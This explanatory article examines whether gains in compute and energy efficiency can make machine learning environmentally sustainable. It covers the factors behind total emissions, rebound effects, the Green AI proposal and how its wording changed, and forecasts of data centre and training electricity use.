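# Is efficient machine learning sustainable? The debate over compute per result and total environmental impact

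## What efficiency and sustainability mean in machine learning

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, translation services, spam filters and some weather forecasts depend on it. Most of the work happens in data centres, large buildings full of computers, which use electricity, need cooling and wear out hardware that factories must replace. Engineers have greatly reduced the computation and energy needed for each answer, but the total electricity used by data centres has risen over the same years. Computer scientists, economists and environmental researchers disagree about whether these reductions are enough to make machine learning sustainable, partly because people use "efficient" and "sustainable" to mean several different things.

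*Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the "sustainability of ML" from "ML for sustainability", which means using machine learning to help other industries cut their emissions. The efficiency debate is about what machine learning itself consumes.

### Training, inference and compute

During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model does well on example data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Language model providers count and price the work in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one.

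Developers test many designs on smaller runs before a full training run. Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications*, cite an estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. A published figure that covers only the final run therefore leaves out most of the development work.

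For a model with many users, inference soon uses more electricity than training. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) illustrate this with a rough calculation in *The environmental impact of ICT*. They compare an outside estimate of 7,200 megawatt-hours (MWh) for training OpenAI's GPT-4 with the 2.5 billion queries a day that ChatGPT received by July 2025. At 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) each, those queries use 750 MWh a day, so ten days of queries use more electricity than the training did. The result is useful only as an order of magnitude, because it compares one model's training with queries that several models served, but it fits what companies have reported. Facebook's AI researchers in 2022 put the split at 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference, and Wright and colleagues put deployment at up to 90% of a model's lifetime compute.

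Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FPO), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An FPO count does not depend on the machine, so a developer can compare two designs before running either. Dainelli and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the count cannot be converted into a figure for energy or carbon without more information.

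### From one result to total emissions

Call any useful output a result: one answer from a chatbot, one labelled photograph, one trained model. The emissions from all results together are then a product of five factors, plus a separate amount for the hardware:

Total emissions = number of results × compute per result × energy per unit of compute × PUE × carbon intensity + embodied emissions

Multiplying FPOs per result by kilowatt-hours (kWh) per FPO and by grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh gives grams of CO2-equivalent per result. The product of the five factors is the operational emissions, which come from the electricity that runs the hardware. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and buildings.

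| Factor | What lowers it | Which kind of efficiency includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | Less use | None |
| Compute per result | Smaller models, better algorithms | Compute, energy, emissions |
| Energy per unit of compute | Better chips, fewer idle chips | Energy, emissions |
| PUE | Better cooling and power supply | Energy (for the whole building), emissions |
| Carbon intensity | Cleaner electricity, another place or hour | Emissions |
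| Embodied emissions (added) | Fewer or longer-lasting machines | Usually none |

Efficiency can mean compute, energy or emissions per result, and a claim about one does not establish the same claim about the others. None of the three measures how many results are produced.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by what its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Dainelli and colleagues give a global average of about 1.57. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest operators have levelled off at around 1.1. Moving a job from an average building to one of those sites cuts its electricity use by 30%. Further work on cooling and power supply there could save at most 9% of the remaining electricity.

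Carbon intensity varies far more. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of about 7 grams per kWh in Sweden, 43 in France and 554 in Poland, so the same job emits nearly 80 times as much on the Polish grid as on the Swedish one. Carbon intensity can also fall without any effort from model developers. In Britain it fell by about 70% in a decade, as the country phased out coal and more than doubled its renewable generation.

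Embodied emissions are harder to fit into the chain because manufacturing releases them before the machine produces its first result. Accountants spread them over the hardware's expected life and assign each project a portion based on its share of machine time. Many studies leave them out. Xie and colleagues, for example, count only emissions from electricity generation.

In practice, people often start from a measured run instead of an FPO count. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson and colleagues (2022) multiply hours of training by number of processors, average power per processor and PUE, then by carbon intensity. Multiplying hours, processors and power gives the same electricity use that the longer equation calculates from compute per result and energy per unit of compute. The shorter formula has no term for the number of runs.

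Environmental researchers were splitting total impact into factors long before they turned to machine learning. The IPAT equation, which Paul Ehrlich proposed in 1972, sets impact equal to population times affluence times technology. *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks* (2011) describes the climate version, the Kaya identity, which sets emissions equal to population times GDP per head times energy per unit of GDP times emissions per unit of energy. These equations are true by definition, so they cannot show whether changing one factor will change another, which is largely what the debate over machine learning is about.

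Total electricity use can be calculated by multiplying the mean use per result by the number of results, but companies often publish a median instead. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled requests to large language models and got a median of 0.297 Wh and a mean of 0.797 Wh, because a minority of long tasks use far more electricity than ordinary chat. Multiplying the median by the number of requests therefore gives little more than a third of the modelled total. Requests also outnumber the prompts that people type, since one prompt can set off several calls to the model. In their case study of Australian universities, using the median and counting prompts instead of requests together understate present-day electricity use by a factor of about 3.4.

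The mean energy per request also depends on the mix of tasks. In the same model, a general chat request averages 0.261 Wh and a deep problem-solving request 5.464 Wh. If one in ten chat requests became a deep problem-solving request, the mean would triple from 0.261 Wh to about 0.78 Wh. Halving the energy of both kinds of task would then reduce the mean to 0.39 Wh, still 50% higher than at the start.

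### A worked example

A hypothetical translation service handles a million documents a day, and its computers use 1 Wh of electricity per document, or 1,000 kWh a day. With a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh, its operational emissions are 480 kg a day. Its engineers then halve the energy per document to 0.5 Wh, but traffic triples to three million documents a day. The computers now use 1,500 kWh a day, and operational emissions rise to 720 kg.

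If the energy used per result halves while the number of results triples, total energy use rises by 50%. After a halving, the total falls only if the number of results less than doubles.

### Three tests of "enough"

People who ask whether efficiency is sufficient tend to have one of three tests in mind, often without saying which.

*Less harm per result.* The translation service passes this test. Google also passes by a wide margin. It reported that the energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year and the carbon footprint 44-fold, and it credited both software and purchases of clean energy. The test suits a researcher choosing between two models for a fixed job, because the number of results is the same either way.

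*A falling total.* The translation service fails this test, as did data centres as a whole between 2015 and 2022, on International Energy Agency figures reproduced by Rottenberg and colleagues. Workloads rose by 340%, while electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340. Electricity per workload must therefore have fallen by roughly 60 to 70%, yet the total rose by 20 to 70%. The total footprint can also include all the energy, emissions, water and materials used, over every result produced. The European Commission's method for assessing a product's life cycle has 16 indicators, including water use and acidification, so a sector's emissions could fall while its water use did not.

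Sustainability can also mean keeping total impact within a fixed environmental limit, whether that total is rising or falling. If the translation service had a limit of 400 kg a day, it was over the limit before traffic grew; with a limit of 1,000 kg, it is still within it after tripling its output. The usual reference point is the nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how far human activity can push the Earth's natural systems before it risks serious damage. *Toward Responsible AI Use* (2023) contrasts them with "weak sustainability", which lets economic or human gains make up for losses of nature. The boundaries apply to the whole planet, and no physical threshold exists for translation services or machine learning, so somebody has to decide what share of each limit an activity may use. A cap expresses that decision as a fixed limit on total energy, emissions or capacity, regardless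 of efficiency.

### Rebound and backfire

Rebound is the share of an expected saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use. Backfire, which many writers call the Jevons paradox, is rebound above 100%, so total use is higher than it would have been without the efficiency gain.

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, illustrate rebound with an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh a year. A more efficient one should save 10 kWh. If cheaper cooling leads people to use 1 kWh more, the rebound is 10%. The formula in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) amounts to the same thing:

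Rebound (%) = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100

Both savings are relative to a world in which the efficiency gain never happened, and nobody can observe that world. The translation service shows how much hangs on it. Its electricity use went from 1,000 to 1,500 kWh a day. What that implies about rebound depends on how many documents customers would have sent to the old, less efficient model:

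| Documents a day without the better model | Electricity without it (kWh) | Expected saving (kWh) | Actual saving (kWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1.5 million | 1,500 | 750 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 | −500 | 200% (backfire) |

If customers would have sent three million documents anyway, perhaps because the company had opened in new countries, the better model saved 1,500 kWh a day and there was no rebound. A rising total is therefore not enough to prove rebound or backfire. Rebound can also cancel most of the saving while the total still falls.

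Writers on AI are often looser with these terms. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) uses "Jevons paradox" for effects that offset the promised savings "partly or fully", and *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the systemic environmental risks of AI, uses it as another name for rebound. So an author who refers to the Jevons paradox may mean a rebound of 20%, which leaves 80% of the expected savings, or one of 120%, which makes the environmental impact greater than it would have been without the efficiency gain.

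### Who holds which view

The most optimistic writers expect efficiency to reduce machine learning's total environmental impact. In "The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink," Patterson and colleagues predict this for training. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet noted in 2021 that alarming forecasts of computing's electricity use during the dot-com boom had not come true. In "Green AI," Schwartz and colleagues recommend that researchers judge a model on its computational efficiency as well as its accuracy.

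Wright and colleagues want work on efficiency to continue but call efficiency "only a partial solution", partly because it leaves much of the hardware's footprint untouched. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) go further in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, arguing that a more efficient model does not necessarily lower total consumption and that an increase is "highly plausible".

Gillingham and colleagues, energy economists writing about energy use in general and well before the chatbot boom, found little support for backfire, in which efficiency gains increase total energy use. They also count the extra use that efficiency encourages as a benefit to the people who enjoy it, so society is worse off only if the harm from added pollution outweighs that benefit. They concede that the evidence is thin on rebound across a whole economy, especially where efficiency leads to new inventions.

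Wiesner and colleagues apply the strictest of the three tests, the fixed limit. They argue that demand for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps, has no natural limit, and they propose caps on resource use or taxes high enough to have a similar effect. LIMITS, a community of computing researchers, takes a similar view, starting from the idea that growth has ecological bounds. Yet *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) reports that about 60% of the community's papers mention efficiency and only about 20% also discuss rebound, in which efficiency leads to growth in use.

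## The Green AI proposal and what it claimed

The term "Green AI" comes from Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni, who worked on it at the Allen Institute for AI. In *Green AI* (2019), they asked machine learning researchers to judge work on its efficiency as well as its accuracy. In 2020 they published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, with several changes that loosened the proposal.

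The Green AI proposal had two aims. The first was to reduce the environmental impact of AI research, as Strubell and colleagues had recently estimated high carbon emissions from training language models. The second was to open the field to students and academics who were shut out by expensive experiments, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a paper that a leading conference would accept.

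### Red AI and the cost of a result

Schwartz and colleagues used "Red AI" for research that pursues higher accuracy through massive computing power, in effect "buying" stronger results. They reproduced a chart on which the compute used to train leading models grew 300,000-fold in six years. To show where the compute goes, they offered a simple equation:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is a research result, usually a trained model and its test score, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The other three letters stand for the things that a research team pays for:

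| Term | Meaning | An expensive case they cite |
|---|---|---|
| E | Cost of running the model on one example | The best version of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips for a single game |
| D | Number of training examples | Facebook researchers trained an image model on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures |
| H | Number of experiments with hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training | Google researchers trained over 12,800 networks while searching for a good design |

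Suppose a team is building a program that labels photographs. The model needs 4 billion floating-point operations (FPO) per photo, the training set holds a million photos, and the team tries 20 settings. Multiplying these gives 80 quadrillion FPO. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total. If the team halves both the FPO per photo and the number of photos but tries 80 settings instead of 20, the total is still 80 quadrillion.

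The true figure would be higher, because training usually runs through the data many times and the equation has no term for these repeated passes. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged this, and they also acknowledged that some settings take more compute to try than others. The equation is mainly useful for showing work that a published score leaves out. Researchers often underreported H, and most efficiency research at the time dealt only with E, because engineers wanted models that would run on phones or in self-driving cars.

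Each term also brings diminishing returns. Schwartz and colleagues gave figures for ResNet, a family of image-recognition models of different sizes, on the standard ImageNet test:

| Layers in the model | FPO per image (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 70.1% |
| 34 | 3.7 | 73.6% |
| 50 | 4.1 | 76.0% |
| 101 | 7.8 | 77.4% |
| 152 | 11.6 | 78.4% |

Going from 34 layers to 50 raises accuracy by 2.4 points and adds 0.4 billion FPO per image, while going from 50 to 152 adds 7.5 billion for the same gain. Returns diminish over the whole range, but some gains take little extra computation, and Green AI was meant to encourage those.

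Schwartz and colleagues recorded what 60 papers from three leading conferences claimed as their main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result. The NeurIPS share was 55%, largely because many theoretical papers there prove how quickly a method converges on an answer.

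The sample is small. If the 60 papers were split evenly between conferences, one paper would change a conference's percentage by five points. The sample also records what authors claimed, which is weak evidence of how much compute they used. Even with both problems, the gap at ACL and CVPR between the share of papers claiming accuracy and the share claiming efficiency is wide enough to be meaningful.

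### Why they chose floating-point operations

Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure for fairly comparing models developed in different places, at different times and on different machines. They considered four alternatives to FPO and found a problem with each.

- Carbon emissions are what people want to reduce, but they depend on the local electricity supply.
- Electricity use depends on the hardware.
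- Running time depends on the hardware too, and on whatever else the machine is doing.
- The number of parameters can mislead. AlexNet, an image model from 2012, has 61.1 million parameters and needs 0.7 billion FPO per image. The 152-layer ResNet has slightly fewer parameters and needs more than 16 times as many operations.

A model's design determines its floating-point operation (FPO) count. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 table takes a million multiplications and just under a million additions. Adding up the operations in every step gives the count for the whole model.

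A later disclosure illustrates the appeal of FPO as a measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) records that AI21 Labs gave three figures for its main model in 2024: 6 × 10²³ FPO, between 570,000 and 760,000 kWh of electricity, and between 2 and 300 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The compute is a single number, while the top of the carbon range is 150 times the bottom. Anyone comparing model designs would prefer the FPO figure, although it cannot be converted into a carbon figure without other data.

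In 2019 Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged two limits of FPO. It ignores memory use, which can also add to energy use and cost, and two implementations of the same model can need very different amounts of processing work. In 2020 they added a third limit, which they called the most important. Energy use also depends on things FPO does not capture, such as communication between a computer's components. They also changed "strongly correlated" to "often correlated" when describing the link between FPO and running time.

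"Green AI" also asked researchers to report the FPO cost for each term of the equation and to publish curves of performance against budget, because the best model at a small budget may not be the best at a large one. It asked conference reviewers to give credit for efficiency even when a paper sets no accuracy record. It praised the release of trained models, which saves other teams from repeating the training.

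### Whether Green AI claims that efficiency is enough

Schwartz and colleagues do not say in either version that efficiency is insufficient for sustainability, and they do not discuss rebound in either. Neither point appears in the 22 footnotes of the printed 2020 article. The closest remark is that smaller models often take longer to run, so reducing one kind of resource use can increase another. This is a trade-off within one result and does not concern how many results people produce.

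The printed version of "Green AI" lists among its "key insights" that Green AI research will "decrease AI's environmental footprint and increase its inclusivity". The line under the title makes a similar claim about the carbon footprint of AI research. In the body of the article, Schwartz and colleagues write more cautiously that if the field accepts efficiency as an important measure, researchers "will have the option" of working on it, with a positive effect on the environment. They did not estimate AI's total footprint in the article or later, so no calculation supports the stronger prediction.

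*Green AI* acknowledged that costs were rising. It warned that the financial and environmental cost of ever larger models "will not decrease soon" and gave this as the reason for its proposal. Schwartz later repeated the worry in Science News for Students' *Training AI to be really smart poses risks to climate*, where he described "a troubling trend" and expected emissions from training and using models to keep growing. One can worry about the total environmental impact and still believe that efficiency will reduce it.

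*Green AI* is therefore the wrong source for the claim that efficiency cannot make machine learning sustainable. Wright and colleagues made that claim in *Communications of the ACM*, and their argument that "efficiency alone is not enough" appears in *Sustainability and Computing*. The rebound argument also comes from later writers, such as Luccioni and colleagues. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) stretch the proposal slightly when they describe Green AI as a call to consider environmental impact alongside accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues proposed efficiency as the criterion alongside accuracy, and they rejected carbon as the way to measure it.

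### What the proposal leaves open

Green AI offers a way to pass the easiest of the three tests of "enough", which is less harm per result. Whether it would also reduce total harm depends on factors the proposal does not cover.

The equation's most basic omission is how many models researchers develop and how often people use them. It gives only the compute used to develop one model. In the photo-labelling example, development took 80 quadrillion FPO. If a service then runs the model on 100 million photos a day, it uses 400 quadrillion FPO every day. Schwartz and colleagues knew that inference uses most of the compute for models in commercial use, but they were writing about research, where teams train models far more often. They proposed a standard for judging papers, which readers now apply to an industry with more than a billion users.

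The wording also became weaker between the two versions:

| Subject | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Red AI | Uses massive computing power to reach record accuracy | Uses massive computing power "while disregarding the cost" |
| Green AI | New results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it" | New results "while taking into account the computational cost" |
| Reporting | Papers "could be required to" plot accuracy against cost and training-set size | Papers "can" plot performance against training-set size |
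| Expected progress | Less computation with little loss of performance, or even better performance | More performance from a given budget, or less computation with little loss |

A project that needs ten times the compute of its predecessor is not Green AI under the 2019 definition, but it could arguably qualify under the 2020 definition if the team reports the compute used and gets good results relative to that amount. The 2020 definition still encourages "a reduction in resources spent" but does not require one.

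The last row of the table matters most for the total. Suppose the photo-labelling team can use up to 80 quadrillion FPO and finds a way to halve E. It can do the same work with half the computation, or it can try 40 settings instead of 20 and get a better model for the same electricity. For the researcher, both are equally good uses of an efficient method, and both count as progress under the 2020 conclusion, but only the first saves energy.

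In 2020 Schwartz and colleagues also discussed incentives. They wrote that rising costs are a "natural economic motivation" for efficiency, and that prices might eventually force even researchers with large budgets to economise. This is plausible, but if high costs restrain spending, a method that lowers them also weakens the restraint. They did not address this possibility.

"Green AI" called its approach "a valuable option, not an exclusive mandate" and described Red AI work as extremely valuable. The proposal encouraged more researchers to choose efficiency but left others free to keep scaling up, and nothing in it would stop total compute from rising if enough researchers or companies did so.

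### Later definitions

Other researchers have since used the term Green AI to cover much more than FPO. *A Green(er) World for A.I.* (2023), which draws on data from the MIT SuperCloud, a shared computing system, applies it to an "energy-aware ecosystem" that includes how data centres are run, users' habits and the timing of conference deadlines. The SuperCloud used a lot of electricity from June to August, when solar and wind made up a small share of the supply, and the paper suggests spreading deadlines over the year or moving them to follow cooler months. It describes the analysis as preliminary, since hot weather also raises the demand for cooling.

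They model the problem as minimising a data centre's energy use while keeping its activity above an acceptable minimum. The model sets no upper limit on activity, so it has the same gap as the original proposal.

Rojahn and Grum (2025), also titled *Green AI*, reviewed 103 studies and proposed a definition that covers energy, carbon, water and the materials in hardware, from manufacture to disposal. A model that needs few operations but wears out scarce chips could count as green by the 2019 criterion but not by this definition. They keep "Sustainable AI" as a separate, broader term that also covers economic and social aspects. The number of studies in their collection rose from 6 published in 2019 to 24 in 2024, but these counts understate the field because their search terms leaned towards industry and manufacturing.

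### How far researchers and companies adopted it

Researchers now disclose more about their hardware than they did in 2020, but they rarely disclose enough for readers to work out how much compute they used. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language-technology conferences. The share that named a specific graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most machine learning, rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The share that also gave the number of chips rose from about 15% to 49%.

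Naming a GPU does not show how long it ran. Chen and colleagues therefore checked 240 papers that reported GPUs for any clue to consumption, such as running time, number of runs or tokens processed. They found such clues in 92 papers (38.3%), but these generally could not be converted into a common unit. They read only the passages about hardware, so they may have missed some figures. However, the sample excluded papers that named no GPU, so the share across all papers is probably lower.

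Over the same years, the median hardware capacity among papers that gave enough detail rose nearly 14-fold, from about 91 trillion operations per second to 1,248 trillion. Capacity measures maximum speed, not hours of use, but the increase is difficult to reconcile with a shift towards smaller experiments.

Chen and colleagues report more encouraging findings for the aim of access. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84 to 90% of total capacity but only 27 to 32% of citations. Most highly cited papers came from outside that group. The comparison covers only papers that disclosed the hardware used for their experiments, and few of those experiments ran on a laptop.

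Some specialists have written the request for disclosure into guidelines. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) includes a checklist for researchers who build programs that suggest films or products. It covers the whole project's electricity use in kWh, its carbon footprint, and whether the improvement justifies the energy. The project total includes failed and exploratory runs, which H represents in the equation.

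Disclosure is much rarer for released models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, added a field for training emissions in 2022, and Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 0.2% of its entries use it. That figure exaggerates the problem, since many entries are copies or conversions that involved no new training. Wang and colleagues also estimated emissions for 5,227 popular models. Where developers gave no energy figures, the researchers estimated the FPO needed for training and converted them into hours, electricity and carbon. The total came to about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. Outsiders can therefore use FPO to estimate what developers leave out, a use that Schwartz and colleagues did not emphasise.

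Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, tracked environmental disclosure for 754 notable models released since 2010. No developer published energy or emissions figures before 2019. The share who did so peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as models became commercial products. The rise followed the first version of *Green AI*, but growing awareness of AI's environmental impact and more open releases may explain it just as well. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, went to models whose developers gave no environmental information and no data from which to estimate it.

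Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators of openness and cite *Green AI* as one source for the indicators on compute. They found a similar decline in openness, with the average score falling from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because they revised the indicators and added new companies in between. AI21 Labs is a clearer case, since it published its compute, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

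Large providers that publish figures rarely use the measure Schwartz and colleagues recommended. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta reports GPU hours and emissions for training each of its Llama models, and Google reports energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps but leaves out training. Amazon's cloud customers can see emissions by service and region, but not per token. Microsoft does not report AI separately from its other cloud services.

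## The argument that efficiency will outrun demand

Data centres did six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Green AI left open whether using less compute per result would reduce total environmental impact, and optimists often cite this precedent in response. If engineers kept electricity use nearly flat through that growth, they may be able to do the same as AI grows.

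### The precedent of 2010 to 2018

The figures come from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), an article in *Science* by Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues. They wanted to correct widely cited claims that data centres had doubled their electricity use in a decade and would triple or quadruple it in the next. According to IFLScience's *Data centers aren't the energy suckers*, those claims scaled up old electricity figures in line with the growth in computing. Masanet's team instead estimated the total from the stock of servers, storage drives and cooling systems and the efficiency of each.

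Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, reports that electricity use rose 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) to 205, while the number of compute instances grew by 550%, to 6.5 times its 2010 level. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares a physical server with others. Electricity per instance therefore fell by about 84% (1.06 / 6.5 ≈ 0.16), or 20% a year. A virtual machine is not a fixed amount of calculation, so the fall per FPO may have been larger or smaller.

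Several changes produced the saving. Processors did more work per watt and servers wasted less power when idle, so a typical server used a quarter as much electricity per computation in 2018 as in 2010. Operators ran more virtual machines on each physical server, cutting the number of servers per workload to a fifth. The world's stock of servers therefore grew by only 30%. PUE fell by 25%, helped by a shift from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, and storage drives used just over a tenth as much electricity per terabyte.

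Even in these good years, efficiency only kept pace with demand. Computing grew by about 26% a year, while the electricity used per unit of computing fell by 20% a year, which almost cancelled that growth. If computing had grown by 40% a year with the same efficiency gains, data centres would have used about 2.4 times as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010.

Some gains also happen only once. An operator who moves five jobs from five half-idle servers to one busy server cannot save those four machines again. The largest operators are already close to the minimum possible PUE of 1.0, though the rest of the industry has room to improve. In 2022 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, noted that only 15 to 20% of all workloads had moved to the cloud. But AI already runs mostly in large data centres, so it has less to gain from the move.

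Masanet and Koomey did not promise that data centres' electricity use would stay flat. In Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), Masanet said that the remaining efficiency potential would last "several more years" and warned of a possible sharp rise in energy use later in the decade. Koomey said that, with continued effort, known improvements could hold electricity use roughly constant for the next doubling of demand after 2018. At 26% annual growth, demand doubles in three years, so his estimate covered the period to about 2021. Data centres' share of world electricity rose from about 1% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2024.

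Chips are improving more slowly too. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use* (2026), report that the energy efficiency of computing at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards. This slowdown cuts the improvement over a decade from 76-fold to 14-fold. They still see vast potential in specialised chips and better software, since current technology is far from any physical limit, but say "it is not yet clear" whether these gains will be enough to offset the growth in AI use.

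### The failed alarms of the dot-com years

Optimists also cite past forecasts that overestimated computing's electricity use. Castro (2024), in *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use*, recalls a 1990s Forbes article which predicted that half of the electric grid would be powering the internet economy within a decade. In 2020, data centres used about 2% of American electricity. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimates that all computing, including networks, laptops, phones and cryptocurrency, used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

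In 2021 Koomey and Masanet published an article in the journal *Joule* on why such forecasts go wrong. UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* describes four errors:

- Analysts oversimplify, for example by underestimating how fast data centres become more efficient.
- They treat data traffic as if it were energy. Network equipment uses most of its power whether or not it is busy, much as a train needs nearly the same energy with twice the passengers.
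- They project too far ahead. Earlier forecasts missed both virtual machines and the move to the cloud.
- They apply the growth of one part to the whole. Cloud companies' electricity use grew quickly in the 2010s while that of traditional data centres shrank.

These good reasons to distrust an alarming forecast apply equally to a comforting one. Masanet thought that projections of computing's energy use would not be accurate beyond a few years, which also counts against predictions of a plateau a decade out. Deccan Herald's *The internet eats up less energy than you might think* reports that the two researchers told reporters they had not necessarily meant to reassure people, and that Masanet receives research funding from Amazon.

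Optimists can reply that data centres' electricity use has surged before and then levelled off. It roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which prompted a push for efficiency. Growth slowed until 2010, and use then stayed roughly flat for years. Koomey and Masanet see a similar pattern in AI, where companies first bought whatever hardware they could get and turned to efficiency when shortages began to hold them back. They also reject the Jevons paradox as an explanation for the current surge, arguing that demand is growing because the technology is new and would be growing without the efficiency gains. If they are right, each gain saves electricity that companies would otherwise have used, even though total use rises.

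### The forecast for training

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) makes the boldest optimistic claim about machine learning itself. It recommends four practices and illustrates them by comparing two models. The first is a Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, trained that year on a general-purpose graphics chip in an average data centre. The second is Primer, a 2021 design of equal quality, trained on Google's own chips.

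| Practice | What a developer does | Typical reduction claimed | Reduction from Transformer (2017) to Primer (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Choose a more efficient design | 5 to 10 times | 4.2 times |
| Machine | Use chips built for machine learning | 2 to 5 times | 13.7 times |
| Mechanisation | Use a large cloud data centre | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Map | Choose a place with clean electricity (lowers emissions only) | 5 to 10 times | About 9 times |
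| All four | | Up to 100 times for energy, 1,000 for emissions | 83 times for energy, 747 for emissions |

Choosing a better data centre and a cleaner grid accounts for a factor of about 13 in the 747-fold reduction, but a developer can make that change only once. Part of the machine factor also comes from a one-time switch, from a chip designed for graphics to one designed for the task. Further progress has to come from better models and better chips.

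A second example compares two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's GLaM. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. GLaM had seven times as many but used only 8% of them for any one token, and it scored higher. Training GPT-3 took 2.8 times as much energy as training GLaM and caused about 14 times the emissions. Most of the difference in emissions came from the electricity in Oklahoma, where Google trained GLaM, which was about five times cleaner than the American average that applied to GPT-3.

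Patterson and colleagues then measured the electricity that machine learning used across Google, including research, development and everyday use, for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, machine learning used 10 to 15% of the company's electricity but performed 70 to 80% of the FPO. One reason for the gap is that specialised chips use very little energy per calculation. Fetching a number from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a simple operation on it, so they advised researchers to reduce memory traffic and called FPO a poor measure.

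Machine learning's energy use grows if it keeps a steady share of a growing total. Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020, and 15% of that is 2.3 TWh. Its data centres alone used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), and 15% of that would be 6.3 TWh, nearly three times as much.

The forecast is more guarded than the title. Patterson and colleagues predict that the footprint of training will level off and then shrink within the decade "if all ML communities embrace these best practices". They count only operational emissions, and they acknowledge that budgets as well as technology may have kept Google's share stable.

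The main limit of the forecast is that it covers only training, while most of the energy Google used for machine learning went to inference. The footprint of training could therefore plateau as predicted while the total footprint of machine learning kept growing. Patterson and colleagues recognised this and wrote that the goal should be to minimise the combined footprint of training and inference. Using more energy to train a model can reduce the total if the model then takes less energy to run.

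Early evidence on training was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise in emissions within each task, and emissions from machine translation models had fallen since 2019. Later evidence gives the forecast less support. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) started with 897 models from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and found enough information to estimate the chip-hours used to train 234 of them. From those hours, they estimated electricity use, emissions and metal use, including the impact of manufacturing the hardware.

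Energy per training run rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though chips became exponentially more efficient. In a simulation by Morand and colleagues, emissions from training still rose when the electricity supply became 25% cleaner every year from 2019, a rate that would cut carbon intensity by more than 80% in six years.

Their estimates for single models are rough. For BLOOM, an open language model, they calculated 220 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, against published figures of 50 to 80. For GPT-4 they got about 33,000 MWh, more than four times the outside estimate that Rottenberg and colleagues used. Correcting errors of that size would not turn twelve years of exponential growth into a plateau unless the errors had grown steadily. The choice of models is a more serious limitation, because the database collects notable systems, which tend to be ambitious. Unrecorded small models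 could have come to need less energy to train.

None of this strictly refutes a conditional forecast that runs to 2030, since nobody has shown that the whole field adopted all four practices. But developers did adopt the more efficient chips, and mostly used them to train larger models.

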